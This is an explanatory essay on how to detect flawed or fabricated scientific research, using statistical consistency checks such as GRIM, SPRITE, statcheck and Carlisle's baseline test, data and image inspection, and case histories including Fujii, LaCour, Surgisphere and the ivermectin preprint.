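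Hilgard tested a result from *The more you play, the more aggressive you become* (Hasan, Bègue and colleagues, 2013), in which participants played violent or non-violent video games for 20 minutes a day over three days. By the third day, the two groups' hostile expectations differed by 3.5 standard deviations, nearly twice the height difference between men and women. With a difference that large, a random player of the violent games would expect more hostility than a random player of the non-violent games 99% of the time. Hilgard used a stronger manipulation, and its effect was only about half as large.

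Bushman, Hasan and Bègue (2022) replied in *Applied to video game violence, maximal positive controls...* that his control was not maximal. His participants watched a little over two minutes of gameplay in one session, while theirs played for an hour in total, and they expected the effect to build up. They also objected that his manipulation worked directly and theirs indirectly, and said that other studies of media violence had reported even larger effects.

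The point about duration has some merit, since nobody can prove that a control is the strongest possible. But the point about directness seems to support Hilgard, because a direct manipulation should have a bigger effect than an indirect one. The larger effects in other studies may be exaggerated too. Bushman and colleagues consider an exact replication the gold standard. It would be more convincing than a control, but it would take three sessions instead of one.

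### Why small studies exaggerate

Small studies routinely produce implausibly large effects, even without mistakes or fraud, if researchers publish only significant results. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is also 0.10. An estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 0.196. So any significant result in the right direction is at least about twice the true effect.

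Only about 17% of such studies would get a significant result in the right direction, and the estimates from that 17% would average 0.25. With 16 times as many participants, the standard error would fall to 0.025. About 98% of studies would then get a significant result in the right direction, and those studies would overstate the effect by only about 1% on average.

For this reason, van Aert and van Assen (*Examining reproducibility in psychology*, 2017) treat a significant original effect as probably too large when they combine it with a replication. Researchers who plan a new study around an effect that is too large will recruit too few participants. If the true effect is a quarter of the published one, the study needs 16 times as many participants as planned.

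When two studies report the same p-value, the one with the larger estimate also has the larger standard error, so it is the noisier study. Many people would still find a large effect with p = 0.03 more impressive than a small one with the same p-value. Gelman and colleagues cite two small surveys in which women were three times as likely to wear red or pink on certain days of their menstrual cycle. The result was significant, but follow-up studies, some by the same researchers, did not replicate it.

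### Too many significant results in one paper

Low power can also be detected in papers that report several experiments. If each of five experiments has a 60% chance of a significant result, all five will be significant only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Ioannidis and Trikalinos turned this idea into a test in 2007. *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias* (Francis, 2013) explains how the analyst estimates each experiment's power from its reported effect size, then calculates how many significant results to expect. If a paper has many more than that, its authors may have left out failed experiments or tried several analyses.

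Francis used the test to criticise a series of psychology papers. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn objected that Francis had published only the cases where he found an excess, which is itself a form of selective reporting. If an analyst checks 100 honest papers and flags any result with a probability below 10%, up to about ten will look suspicious by chance.

Simonsohn also argued that the test is unnecessary because selective publication is already known to be nearly universal, given that more than 95% of the results psychologists report support their hypotheses. Readers want to know whether an effect remains after correcting for it. This is a good objection to using the test to decide whether a claim is true, because a paper that omits failed studies can still be right. But an excess is still a reason to discount the reported effect size and to ask the authors what other studies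 they ran.

### What people who do similar work notice

Some oddities are obvious only to people who have tried the same kind of research. In December 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a single conversation with a gay canvasser made voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted nine months and spread to other people in the household. This was surprising, judging by a later survey of 1,700 people that Gelman and colleagues describe. In that survey, knowing someone in an affected group, such as a gay person, mostly moved attitudes by no more than 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

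The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and began a similar one. They became worried when far fewer people agreed to join their pilot survey than LaCour had reported. They contacted the survey company he had supposedly used, and its staff knew nothing about the project. With Peter Aronow, they then found that the first round of answers closely matched an existing national survey and that the later rounds lacked the usual noise.

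They published their findings in May 2015, and Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. LaCour did not produce the original data and admitted through his lawyer that he had misdescribed the payments to participants and the study's funding. *Science* retracted the paper that month.

Practical knowledge also mattered in the case of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that an MIT doctoral student in economics posted in November 2024. It described a large US company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in a randomised order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two leading MIT economists, praised the work.

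In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked them how the tool worked, and how a laboratory he had never heard of could have gained so much from it. They couldn't resolve his doubts and took the matter to MIT, which reviewed the paper confidentially. In May 2025 the university announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It cited student privacy and did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the review found.

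The economists were well qualified to judge the study's design, which looked excellent, but less able to judge whether a materials laboratory could work as the paper described. The 44% effect alone would not have exposed the paper, because few people knew how much such a tool should help.

### When a large effect is real

The check is least reliable for new technologies. Everyone gets hungry, so Lakens could argue that everyone would already know if hunger had a huge effect. That argument doesn't apply to a treatment nobody has tried. When doctors first gave insulin to a patient in 1922, the best treatment for type 1 diabetes was a near-starvation diet that delayed death. Anyone who used the diet as a benchmark would have found insulin's effect unbelievable. But other doctors could soon see the same recovery in their own patients.

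A large effect can even make a causal claim more believable. In the 1950s some scientists suggested that an inherited trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers to explain the difference. Nobody knew of a trait that met this condition. A much smaller difference in risk would have been easier to attribute to an inherited trait.

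Benchmarks can also mislead in fields that researchers have studied for decades. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes had reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Their study covered a different topic and had a shorter follow-up than LaCour and Green's, but it showed that one conversation can have a lasting effect. A reader who had rejected the earlier paper because lasting persuasion seemed impossible would have reached the right conclusion from a false premise.

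## Checking whether the reported numbers can be true

Some errors show up in a paper's arithmetic alone. If a paper reports that 31% of its 25 participants were women, the figure must be wrong, because 7 women would be 28% and 8 would be 32%. The same reasoning works for averages of whole numbers.

### Averages that cannot occur

Suppose 25 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 7. Their answers must add up to a whole number, so the average must be a whole number divided by 25. A total of 86 gives an average of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so the average can't be 3.47.

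*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) turned this into a quick check. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. A reader multiplies the reported average by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by the number of people again. Here 3.47 × 25 is 86.75, which rounds to 87, and 87/25 is 3.48. This differs from the reported 3.47, so the reported average is impossible.

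The check works best on small groups. If a paper reports averages to two decimals, the average for 25 people can end in only 25 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the check would catch about 75% of random errors. With 75 people it would catch only about 25%, and with 100 or more, none. It is more likely to catch at least one error when a paper has several. If six averages from groups of 75 are wrong, there is only an 18% chance that all six look possible. Questionnaires with several items are harder to check, because each person contributes several answers. If 25 people answer five items each, the overall average is based on 125 answers, and any two-decimal value can occur.

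Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test 71 of them. Of those, 36 (51%) had at least one average that seemed impossible, and 16 had several. They requested the data for the 21 more serious cases and received data or details for nine. All nine articles contained reporting errors.

Most of the causes were mundane. Several authors had misreported their sample sizes. Another had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, so the formula treated one group's average and standard deviation as data from the other group. But one article had so many errors that Brown and Heathers thought the case for retracting it was strong. Nine out of nine is encouraging, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because these were some of the worst cases and authors with more to hide may have refused.

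These checks sometimes flag numbers that are possible. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several averages that looked impossible. The experimenters replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible. Ages can cause the same problem if the researchers recorded fractions of a year. The number of decimal places reported also matters, even if the last digit is zero. Sixteen whole-number scores can average 3.4, because 54/16 is 3.375, but they can't average 3.40.

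A related test, GRIMMER, checks whether a reported standard deviation is possible. For example, 18 whole numbers with an average of 3.44 must add up to 62. For their standard deviation to be 2.47, their squares would have to add up to 317. That is impossible because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so if the numbers have an even total, their squares must too.

### Reconstructing possible data

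An average and a standard deviation can each be possible but together imply very strange data. *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced SPRITE, a program that searches for datasets that fit both. It starts with random values that have the right average. It then repeatedly raises one value and lowers another, which keeps the average the same but changes the spread, until the standard deviation also matches.

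Heathers and colleagues tried SPRITE on a study from Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which tested whether children eat more vegetables when the vegetables have attractive names. In the comparison group, 45 children reportedly took an average of 19.4 carrots, with a standard deviation of 19.9. SPRITE could reproduce these figures only if at least one child took 41 or more carrots. With a maximum of exactly 41, almost every child would have had to take either none or 41. In a more natural-looking dataset that also matched the figures, some children took over 50.

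In a later correction, the authors said that the "carrots" were matchstick pieces, each a quarter of a carrot, and that the children were 3 to 5 years old, not 8 to 11. The journal eventually retracted the paper, citing a problem with its funding statement. SPRITE had correctly indicated that something was wrong with the description, but it could not have identified the specific error.

Readers can find some contradictions without a program. Another of Wansink's papers reported that 77% of men rated steak as a comfort food at 4 or 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that their average rating was 3.2. The lowest possible average would be 3.3, with all of those men choosing 4 and the rest choosing 1.

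SPRITE searches at random, so it can miss a solution that exists. It found a solution in all 294 test runs on solvable problems, which suggests a failure rate of about 1% or less for data of that kind. A slower program, CORVIDS, lists every solution, so it can prove that none exists. Whether a possible dataset looks odd depends on the subject, so that judgment has no such error rate. Answers that cluster at both ends of a scale would be suspicious for a question about soup but normal for one about abortion.

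### Recomputing p-values

Papers often print a p-value next to the numbers that determine it. For example, a psychologist might write "t(53) = 1.40, p = .04", where 1.40 is the test statistic and 53 is the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. Those two numbers give a p-value of .17, not .04, so the result is not significant. The program statcheck finds such passages in an article and recalculates the p-value.

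In 2016 Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reported running statcheck on about 258,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. About 10% of the p-values did not match their test statistics. Roughly half of the articles had at least one mismatch, and one in eight had a mismatch that changed whether a result was significant.

In the team's comparison with manual checks, statcheck found between 85% and 100% of the real inconsistencies and wrongly flagged between 0% and 4% of the correct results, depending on the settings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 p-values are wrong. At the worst of those rates, statcheck would flag 85 of them and 36 correct ones, so about 70% of its flags would be real errors. Many false alarms come from p-values that researchers deliberately adjusted, for instance because they ran several tests. The program also reads only results in the American Psychological Association's strict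 format, although Pleunes used AI to extend it to other formats in a recent thesis.

### Groups that are too alike

Randomised trials allow another check. Chance alone decides who goes into which group, and papers usually include a table that compares the groups before treatment on variables such as age and weight. Readers can calculate a p-value for each variable from the averages, standard deviations and group sizes. If the average age is 43.31 in one group of 100 people and 42.74 in the other, and both standard deviations are about 8.6, the p-value is 0.64.

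Because only chance can make the groups differ, these baseline p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A value near 1 means that the two averages are almost identical. A single value above 0.8 should occur a fifth of the time, but the probability that ten independent values will all be above 0.8 is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million.

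People who invent a trial want the table to show that the groups were similar. They probably give little thought to the p-values their numbers imply, so they may make the groups more alike than chance would.

John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, developed a way to combine the baseline p-values from a trial into one. As Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe it, the analyst calculates each p-value in two or three ways, including by simulation, and keeps the one closest to 0.5. This gives the trial's authors the benefit of the doubt. The analyst then converts each p-value to a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For k variables, the combined score is

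Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

and converting Z back gives a p-value for the whole trial. Brown (2017), in *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs*, works through an example with p-values of 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.92. The z-scores add up to 4.54, so Z is 4.54/√5 = 2.03 and the combined p-value is 0.98. About 2% of honest trials would have groups at least this alike, which is far too many to justify an accusation.

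### The Fujii case

The method grew out of doubts about Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist who published dozens of trials of drugs against nausea after surgery. In April 2000, Kranke, Apfel and colleagues called his data "incredibly nice" in *Reported data on granisetron and postoperative nausea and vomiting*, after finding that the headache rates in 21 of his trials were more similar than chance would plausibly allow.

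*Can we trust the data?* (Carlisle, 2024) gives an example of the pattern, in which three of 40 patients had a headache in each of three groups, one on placebo and two on medication. If 7.5% of patients get headaches, a group of 40 will have exactly three patients with headaches about 23% of the time, so all three groups will have exactly three about once in 80 trials. One such trial would mean little, but Fujii repeatedly reported similar results.

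*The Fujii story* (Tramèr, 2013) reports that the journal printed a reply from Fujii and did not pursue the matter. Experts writing guidelines on nausea, including Tramèr, left out Fujii's papers without explaining why. Others kept using them. Carlisle included 68 of Fujii's trials in a 2006 review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, because Cochrane's lawyers feared a lawsuit if he excluded them without a formal finding against Fujii.

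In 2012 Carlisle published an analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials. The results for 28 of 33 variables did not follow the distribution that chance would produce, and the probability of the most extreme one occurring by chance was below 1 in 10³³. His calculation was partly wrong. When he and colleagues corrected it in 2015, the number of trials with a p-value below 0.00001 fell from 24 to 12, but the probability of the whole pattern occurring by chance was still below 1 in 10¹⁶.

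After the 2012 analysis, 23 journal editors asked Fujii's institutions to check his work. Tramèr reports that the institutions could authenticate only nine of 192 papers. For the other 183, they found either no original data or no evidence of ethical approval. The University of Tsukuba (2013) confirmed that some experiments had taken place, but not that Fujii had carried them out as described. Journals retracted most of the papers, though counts of the retractions range from 172 to 183.

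The statistics were only part of the reason for this outcome. Toho University, where Fujii then worked, had begun investigating in 2011 after a journal questioned a new manuscript. The 2000 letter had identified the problem correctly, but no one acted on it for more than a decade.

### From one author to thousands of trials

*Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (Carlisle, 2017) applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals. By chance, 10% of combined p-values should fall within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The proportion was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted trials.

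That difference is real, but the method is still not a good detector of fraud. Suppose that 2% of trials are fabricated, and that the method flags fabricated trials as often as retracted ones and honest trials as often as unretracted ones. Among 1,000 trials, it would flag about nine of the 20 fabricated ones and 149 of the 980 honest ones, so only about 5% of flagged trials would be fabricated. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some unretracted trials are probably fabricated too.

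A stricter cutoff of 1 in 10,000 flagged 82 unretracted trials, where chance would produce about one at most. Something is probably wrong with the numbers in most of those 82, or with the assumptions behind the test. But the same cutoff flagged only eight of the 72 retracted trials, seven of them Fujii's.

The survey's best-known consequence, which did not involve fraud, came in 2018, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted and republished a large trial of the Mediterranean diet that Carlisle had flagged. The trial's investigators had found that one site assigned whole clinics to a diet instead of individuals, and that some people had joined the same group as a relative without being randomised. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials* (2019) reported that the method, along with evidence of duplicated images,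 had helped raise doubts about trials by Mario Schietroma's group of extra oxygen during surgery.

Klang and Olsson's sample is newer and broader, covering 568 trials in all areas of medicine, all added to PubMed in February 2022. They found that 26.2% had extreme combined p-values. Groups were too alike in 7.9% of trials and too different in 18.3%, compared with an expected 5% for each.

### What remains after the criticisms

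The most important criticism is that baseline variables are often correlated. Ten p-values above 0.8 have a probability of 1 in 10 million only if the variables are independent. If all ten measured the same thing, the probability would be 1 in 5. Brown looked at a flagged hepatitis trial with three liver scores, one of which was the sum of the other two. The combined probability was 0.00002 with all three scores and 0.001 without the sum.

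Mislabelled standard errors can be just as misleading. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so confusing the two greatly changes the apparent spread. A psoriasis trial with just over 40 patients per group labelled standard deviations as standard errors. Carlisle followed the label and converted them to standard deviations, which gave values for age of around 80 years. With a spread that large, the groups' average ages looked suspiciously close. When Brown used the right values, the evidence against the trial disappeared.

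Rounding also makes groups look more alike. Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, give the example of a trial with 200 patients per group and a standard deviation for age of 10 years, which reports average ages in whole years. They say the p-value would be above 0.99 about 70% of the time. The correct figure is about 37%, because although the averages will differ by less than a year about 68% of the time, they often round to different years. Even 37% is far above the 1% expected without rounding. An analyst can largely avoid the problem by rounding the simulated averages in the same way.

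Skewed data, such as the length of hospital stays, are a smaller concern. The usual formulas work best for data that follow a bell curve, but Klang and Olsson cite simulations in which departures from that shape changed the p-values little.

Klang and Olsson tested how much of their result these problems could explain. Mislabelled standard errors might account for up to 32 of the 149 extreme trials, which would leave 20.6% of all trials with extreme values. Separately, they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of variables in a trial. The share of trials with groups that were too alike then fell to 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance. The share with groups that were too different fell only to 13.7%, and it was still 8.1% at a correlation of 0.8.

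The excess of groups that are too different is the more robust finding but weaker evidence of fabrication. Brown points out that someone inventing a trial has little reason to make the groups differ, because reviewers might notice. Errors in reporting or randomisation are more likely causes. The excess of groups that are too alike is small, and moderate correlations between baseline variables could explain it, although a correlation of 0.4 is probably too high for most sets of these variables.

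Not every field shows a large excess. Levayer and colleagues examined categorical variables such as sex in 167 spine trials and found results close to those expected by chance. Five trials had combined p-values above 0.99, compared with an expected two, and the team had possible explanations for three of the five. The evidence against Fujii was much stronger than the evidence in any of these surveys because the same pattern appeared in so many trials by one author.

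### Which checks to run first

It makes sense to start with quick checks that give a clear answer, because an error found early can explain why a later check fails. Before calculating anything, the reader should find out how many people each average covers, how many items it combines and whether the answers were whole numbers. The reader can then check the percentages and totals, run GRIM and GRIMMER, and check the p-values, in that order. SPRITE is worth running when a standard deviation looks odd given its average.

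The baseline method should come last. It applies only to randomised trials, and the analyst should first remove variables that duplicate each other and check that the standard deviations are sensible. In the psoriasis trial, noticing an age spread of 80 years would have prevented the false alarm. The method is also more convincing when it covers several trials by the same team.

### Why a failed check does not show intent

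The same impossible number can come from a typing mistake or from fraud. Brown and Heathers illustrate this with an invented study of whether drinking Kool-Aid makes people more willing to believe that pigs can fly. The difference between the groups is not significant (p = 0.17) until a dishonest author adds 0.40 to one average and subtracts 0.40 from the other, which brings the p-value below 0.001. Both averages then fail GRIM, but they could also have failed if the author had simply mistyped them.

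The test statistic sometimes helps to tell a typing mistake from fraud. Suppose two groups of 44 people have averages of 5.36 and 4.77, and the software gives a t of 2.31. If the author types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the average becomes impossible. Recalculating t from the printed averages then gives 3.36 instead of 2.31, which suggests a typing mistake. If the printed t had matched the impossible average, a typing mistake would be less likely. But that still wouldn't prove fraud, because a correct average can look impossible if the paper gives the wrong sample size.

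A fair report of a failed check includes the assumptions behind it, for example by saying that the average is impossible if 25 people gave whole-number answers. In *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*, Heathers (2025) says the purpose of this work is to adjust how much readers trust a paper, not to find fraud. Finding out what went wrong usually requires the original data, which is why Carlisle later began asking authors for their spreadsheets.

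## Inspecting raw data, images and the study's history

Peer review is the main check on most papers before publication, but reviewers usually see only the manuscript, and they miss many of its faults. For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed two on average. According to Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, nobody noticed more than five, and 16% noticed none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports affected how many weaknesses they found.

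In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers over several months, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect.

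Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If each finds 29% of the major errors, and they miss errors independently, three reviewers together would find 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same, more obvious errors. Biased randomisation was the error they found most often in all three papers. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

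Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they found a fatal flaw, so these counts probably understate what they noticed. But that doesn't explain the errors left unreported by reviewers who would have accepted the paper, and they reported fewer than the others did.

All of these errors were visible in the manuscript. If someone invents a dataset and analyses it correctly, the manuscript may contain no errors.

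### Reading the spreadsheet

John Carlisle, who developed the baseline test for randomised trials, is also an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*. From February 2017 to March 2020 he checked all 526 randomised trials submitted there. For 153 of them he also had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with one row per participant. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reported how many contained false data. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the false data would have led to its retraction after publication.

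| Trials | Number | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Submitted before March 2019 | 314 | 12 (4%) | 8 (3%) |
| Submitted after the policy changed in March 2019 | 212 | 61 (29%) | 35 (17%) |

Carlisle coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that copied blocks stood out. He plotted each column in the order supplied to look for repeated sequences, and used simulations to estimate how often such repeats would occur by chance. He also looked for impossible values, counted how often each final digit occurred, and recalculated the averages and statistical tests in the manuscript.

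When Carlisle sorted one trial's spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns by age, height and weight, he could see that several segments had been copied. In another trial, one group's columns contained repeated sequences of numbers. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Three trials by one team shared some participants, whose ages, heights or weights had been changed. Carlisle noticed this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together.

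He judged three trials to be zombies without having a spreadsheet for them. One reported 32 patient counts, all of them even. If odd and even counts are equally likely and the counts are independent, the probability that all 32 would be even is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates what spreadsheets add, because Carlisle did not choose the trials at random. At first he asked for data only if he was already suspicious. His reasons included earlier false data from the same authors or institute, text copied from published papers, groups that were unusually alike or different, and implausible results. He obtained 16 spreadsheets this way. In 2019 the journal began asking for data from all authors in the countries that submitted the most manuscripts (Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey).

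After that change, Carlisle had spreadsheets for 137 trials and found false data in 59 of them (43%). Prior suspicion therefore can't explain most of the gap. The rise from 4% to 29% in the share of all submissions in which he found false data is probably the best estimate of what the spreadsheets added, although he may also have become better at finding it. Checks on the summary tables would have missed most of the trials with false data, since 84% of them had unremarkable baseline p-values.

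Carlisle acknowledges that his verdicts are his opinion. His definition of false data includes incorrect calculations, so the 44% is not a rate of fraud. The journal published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what the editors took to be minor, honest errors. Carlisle knew who the authors were and judged some trials more harshly because of what the same people had submitted before. He also found some false data only on a second or third look. No second assessor judged the same spreadsheets without knowing his verdicts, so nobody knows how often another expert would have agreed. The 44% also may not apply to trials from other countries.

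Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later submissions. They relied on the journal's original investigations, so their study does not independently confirm Carlisle's verdicts. They classed 62 trials as concerning, including 35 with problems serious enough to have warranted retraction. The journal had individual patient data for all 35.

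Those 35 trials were hard to recognise in any other way. All were single-centre trials, and they had somewhat fewer authors, but the differences were too small to identify individual trials. A standard risk-of-bias assessment, which covers faults in a trial's design and conduct, didn't help either, since an invented trial can have an excellent design on paper. The assessment rated 34% of the 35 worst trials as high risk, compared with 44% of the trials with milder problems.

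Most authors hand over their data if a journal asks before publication. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) found that authors did so for 59 of 68 trials (87%). After the request, six trial teams reported errors in their own manuscripts, and another withdrew its submission. Asking for data may therefore improve papers even if nobody has time to check all of it.

Data are much harder to get after publication. *Balloon catheter plus concurrent vaginal misoprostol versus vaginal misoprostol alone* (Patabendige, Chan and colleagues, 2026) was meant to pool the data from 22 trials of two ways to induce labour. After more than a year of requests, the team had data from eight. They excluded three of the eight, which had 604 of the 1,253 participants. Two of the excluded datasets had many duplicated rows, and one of these also had long runs of women with exactly the same time from induction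 to delivery. The third had pairs of identical entries and no sign of randomisation. The trial investigators did not explain the discrepancies.

A sample of eight is too small to estimate a general rate, since the 95% confidence interval for three out of eight runs from about 9% to 76%. The trials that shared data may also differ from those that did not, because authors with something to hide have a good reason not to reply.

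### Duplicated images and mass-produced papers

In laboratory biology, the raw data that readers can see are often images. Many papers include western blots, in which dark bands show whether a sample contains a particular protein and roughly how much. The same band should not appear as the result of two different experiments.

In 2016 the microbiologists Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang published a survey of 20,621 papers from 40 journals. Bik checked every paper by eye, the other two reviewed the ones she flagged, and all three agreed that 3.8% contained inappropriately duplicated images. Some authors had used the same image twice. Others had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy, or altered part of it. It is easy to paste the wrong file into a figure by accident, but harder to flip an image or copy a single band that way. The researchers thought at least half of the problematic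 papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

The rate varied widely between journals. It was only 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, whose staff had been screening images in accepted papers since 2002. This suggests that routine screening works, although the journal may also attract more careful authors.

Bik and her colleagues later examined 960 papers from another journal, *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, and found duplications in 59. After contacting the authors, the journal corrected 41 of these papers, retracted five and took no action on 13. Most of the duplications were apparently mistakes made in preparing the figures. A duplicated image is therefore usually a real error, but seldom proof of fraud. The method also finds only reused images, so it misses those fabricated from scratch, for example with an AI image generator.

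Duplicates across papers can expose paper mills, businesses that mass-produce papers and sell authorship. In 2020 Bik and other volunteers linked more than 400 papers, from different authors at different hospitals, whose western blots had the same background and oddly similar bands, some shaped like tadpoles. A reviewer who saw only one of the papers might have found its blots acceptable.

Strange wording is another sign. In 2021 the computer scientists Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé, with Alexander Magazinov, collected what they called tortured phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "bosom peril" for breast cancer. Authors or paper mills had probably run copied text through paraphrasing software to get past plagiarism detectors, and the software had replaced technical terms along with ordinary words. Any specialist would find such phrases absurd,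 so their publication suggests that nobody competent had read the papers closely.

A tortured phrase is good evidence of disguised copying but weaker evidence that the data are false, because an honest author with poor English might also use paraphrasing software. Tortured phrases will probably become rarer, because language models can paraphrase a passage and keep its technical terms.

### Could the study have happened as described?

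Some doubts concern the study's history, such as where the patients came from and who collected the data. For example, a trial might report that one hospital recruited 300 women in six months, all with a complication that affects 1% of pregnancies. If 60% of eligible women agreed to join, the hospital must have seen 500 cases, which implies 50,000 births in six months, or about 270 a day, and few if any hospitals handle that many. For this check, the reader needs only the prevalence of the condition, a plausible consent rate and the size of the hospital.

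People used this kind of reasoning in May 2020, when *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. The study reportedly used the records of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents and linked the drug to a higher death rate. The World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial. The records came from Surgisphere, a small US company run by Sapan Desai, who co-wrote the study.

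Journalists at *The Guardian* in Australia noticed that the study included 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere replied that it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong region. The statistician James Watson then organised an open letter, which more than 100 researchers and clinicians signed. They pointed out that patients on different continents were surprisingly similar. They also doubted the African figures, which would mean that hospitals with Surgisphere's sophisticated record systems had treated about a quarter of the continent's known cases and 40% of those who died.

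Surgisphere refused to give the full data to independent auditors. On 4 June *The Lancet* retracted the study, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's data within an hour. Desai's co-authors said that they could "no longer vouch" for the data. Carlisle calls this illogical, because they had never had access to it. Peer reviewers had not seen the data either. People who questioned the study did so by comparing it with public death counts and with what they knew about hospitals.

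In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his colleagues posted a preprint, a paper that had not been peer reviewed. It reported that ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, greatly reduced deaths from COVID-19. The patient data were available to anyone who looked for them. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, read the preprint for a course assignment in 2021. He found that parts of the introduction matched press releases and websites, with many of the words replaced. In one place "severe acute respiratory syndrome" had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome".

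Lawrence then looked at the spreadsheet, which the authors had put on a file-sharing site behind a password. He guessed the password, 1234. The paper said that all participants were adults, but some in the spreadsheet were under 18. Some patients had died before the trial supposedly began, and the numbers of deaths did not match those in the paper. Nick Brown, one of the inventors of the GRIM test, found at least 79 patient records that seemed to be copies of others, some with small changes. The preprint server Research Square withdrew the paper in July 2021.

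By then several systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, had included it. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) notes that reviews of potentially problematic trials had suggested an impressive reduction in deaths, whereas later high-quality trials found modest or no benefit. The reviewers had followed the usual procedure, which is to judge a trial's methods but assume the trial took place as described.

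### A checklist for systematic reviews

Wilkinson and colleagues developed INSPECT-SR to test that assumption. It is a checklist for people deciding whether to include a randomised trial in a systematic review, and it doesn't require individual patient data. Its 21 checks fall into four domains.

| Domain | Checks | Examples of what reviewers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Notices after publication | 3 | A retraction of this trial, or concerns about the team's other studies |
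| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Late registration, implausibly fast recruitment, methods beyond the team's resources |
| Text and figures | 2 | Copied text, manipulated images |
| Results | 11 | Impossible averages, implausible effects, participant numbers that do not add up |

The reviewer rates each domain as having no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. No formula turns the answers into a verdict, but the overall rating should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain rating. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend excluding trials with serious concerns. For trials with only some concerns, they suggest running the analysis with and without them.

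They began with 76 possible checks from earlier research and a survey of experts, and tried them on trials in 50 existing reviews. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate each item, see a summary of all the ratings and rate it again. A check passed if at least 80% of participants in the second round rated its usefulness at least 7 out of 9. Of the 69 checks in the Delphi survey, 29 passed, and a series of meetings reduced these to 21.

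Forty people then tested a draft. They took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and 37 of them thought their own judgments were reasonable. This suggests that the checklist is practical, but not that its verdicts are correct or that users would agree on them. Wilkinson and colleagues advise having two people assess each trial separately and then confer, but they give no figures for how often users agree.

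The nearest evidence comes from a similar checklist called Research Integrity Assessment. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 206 trials of COVID-19 treatments. A beginner and a more experienced reviewer assessed the trials separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the simplest version of kappa, if two people would agree on 40% of trials by chance, 0.5 means they agree on 70%.

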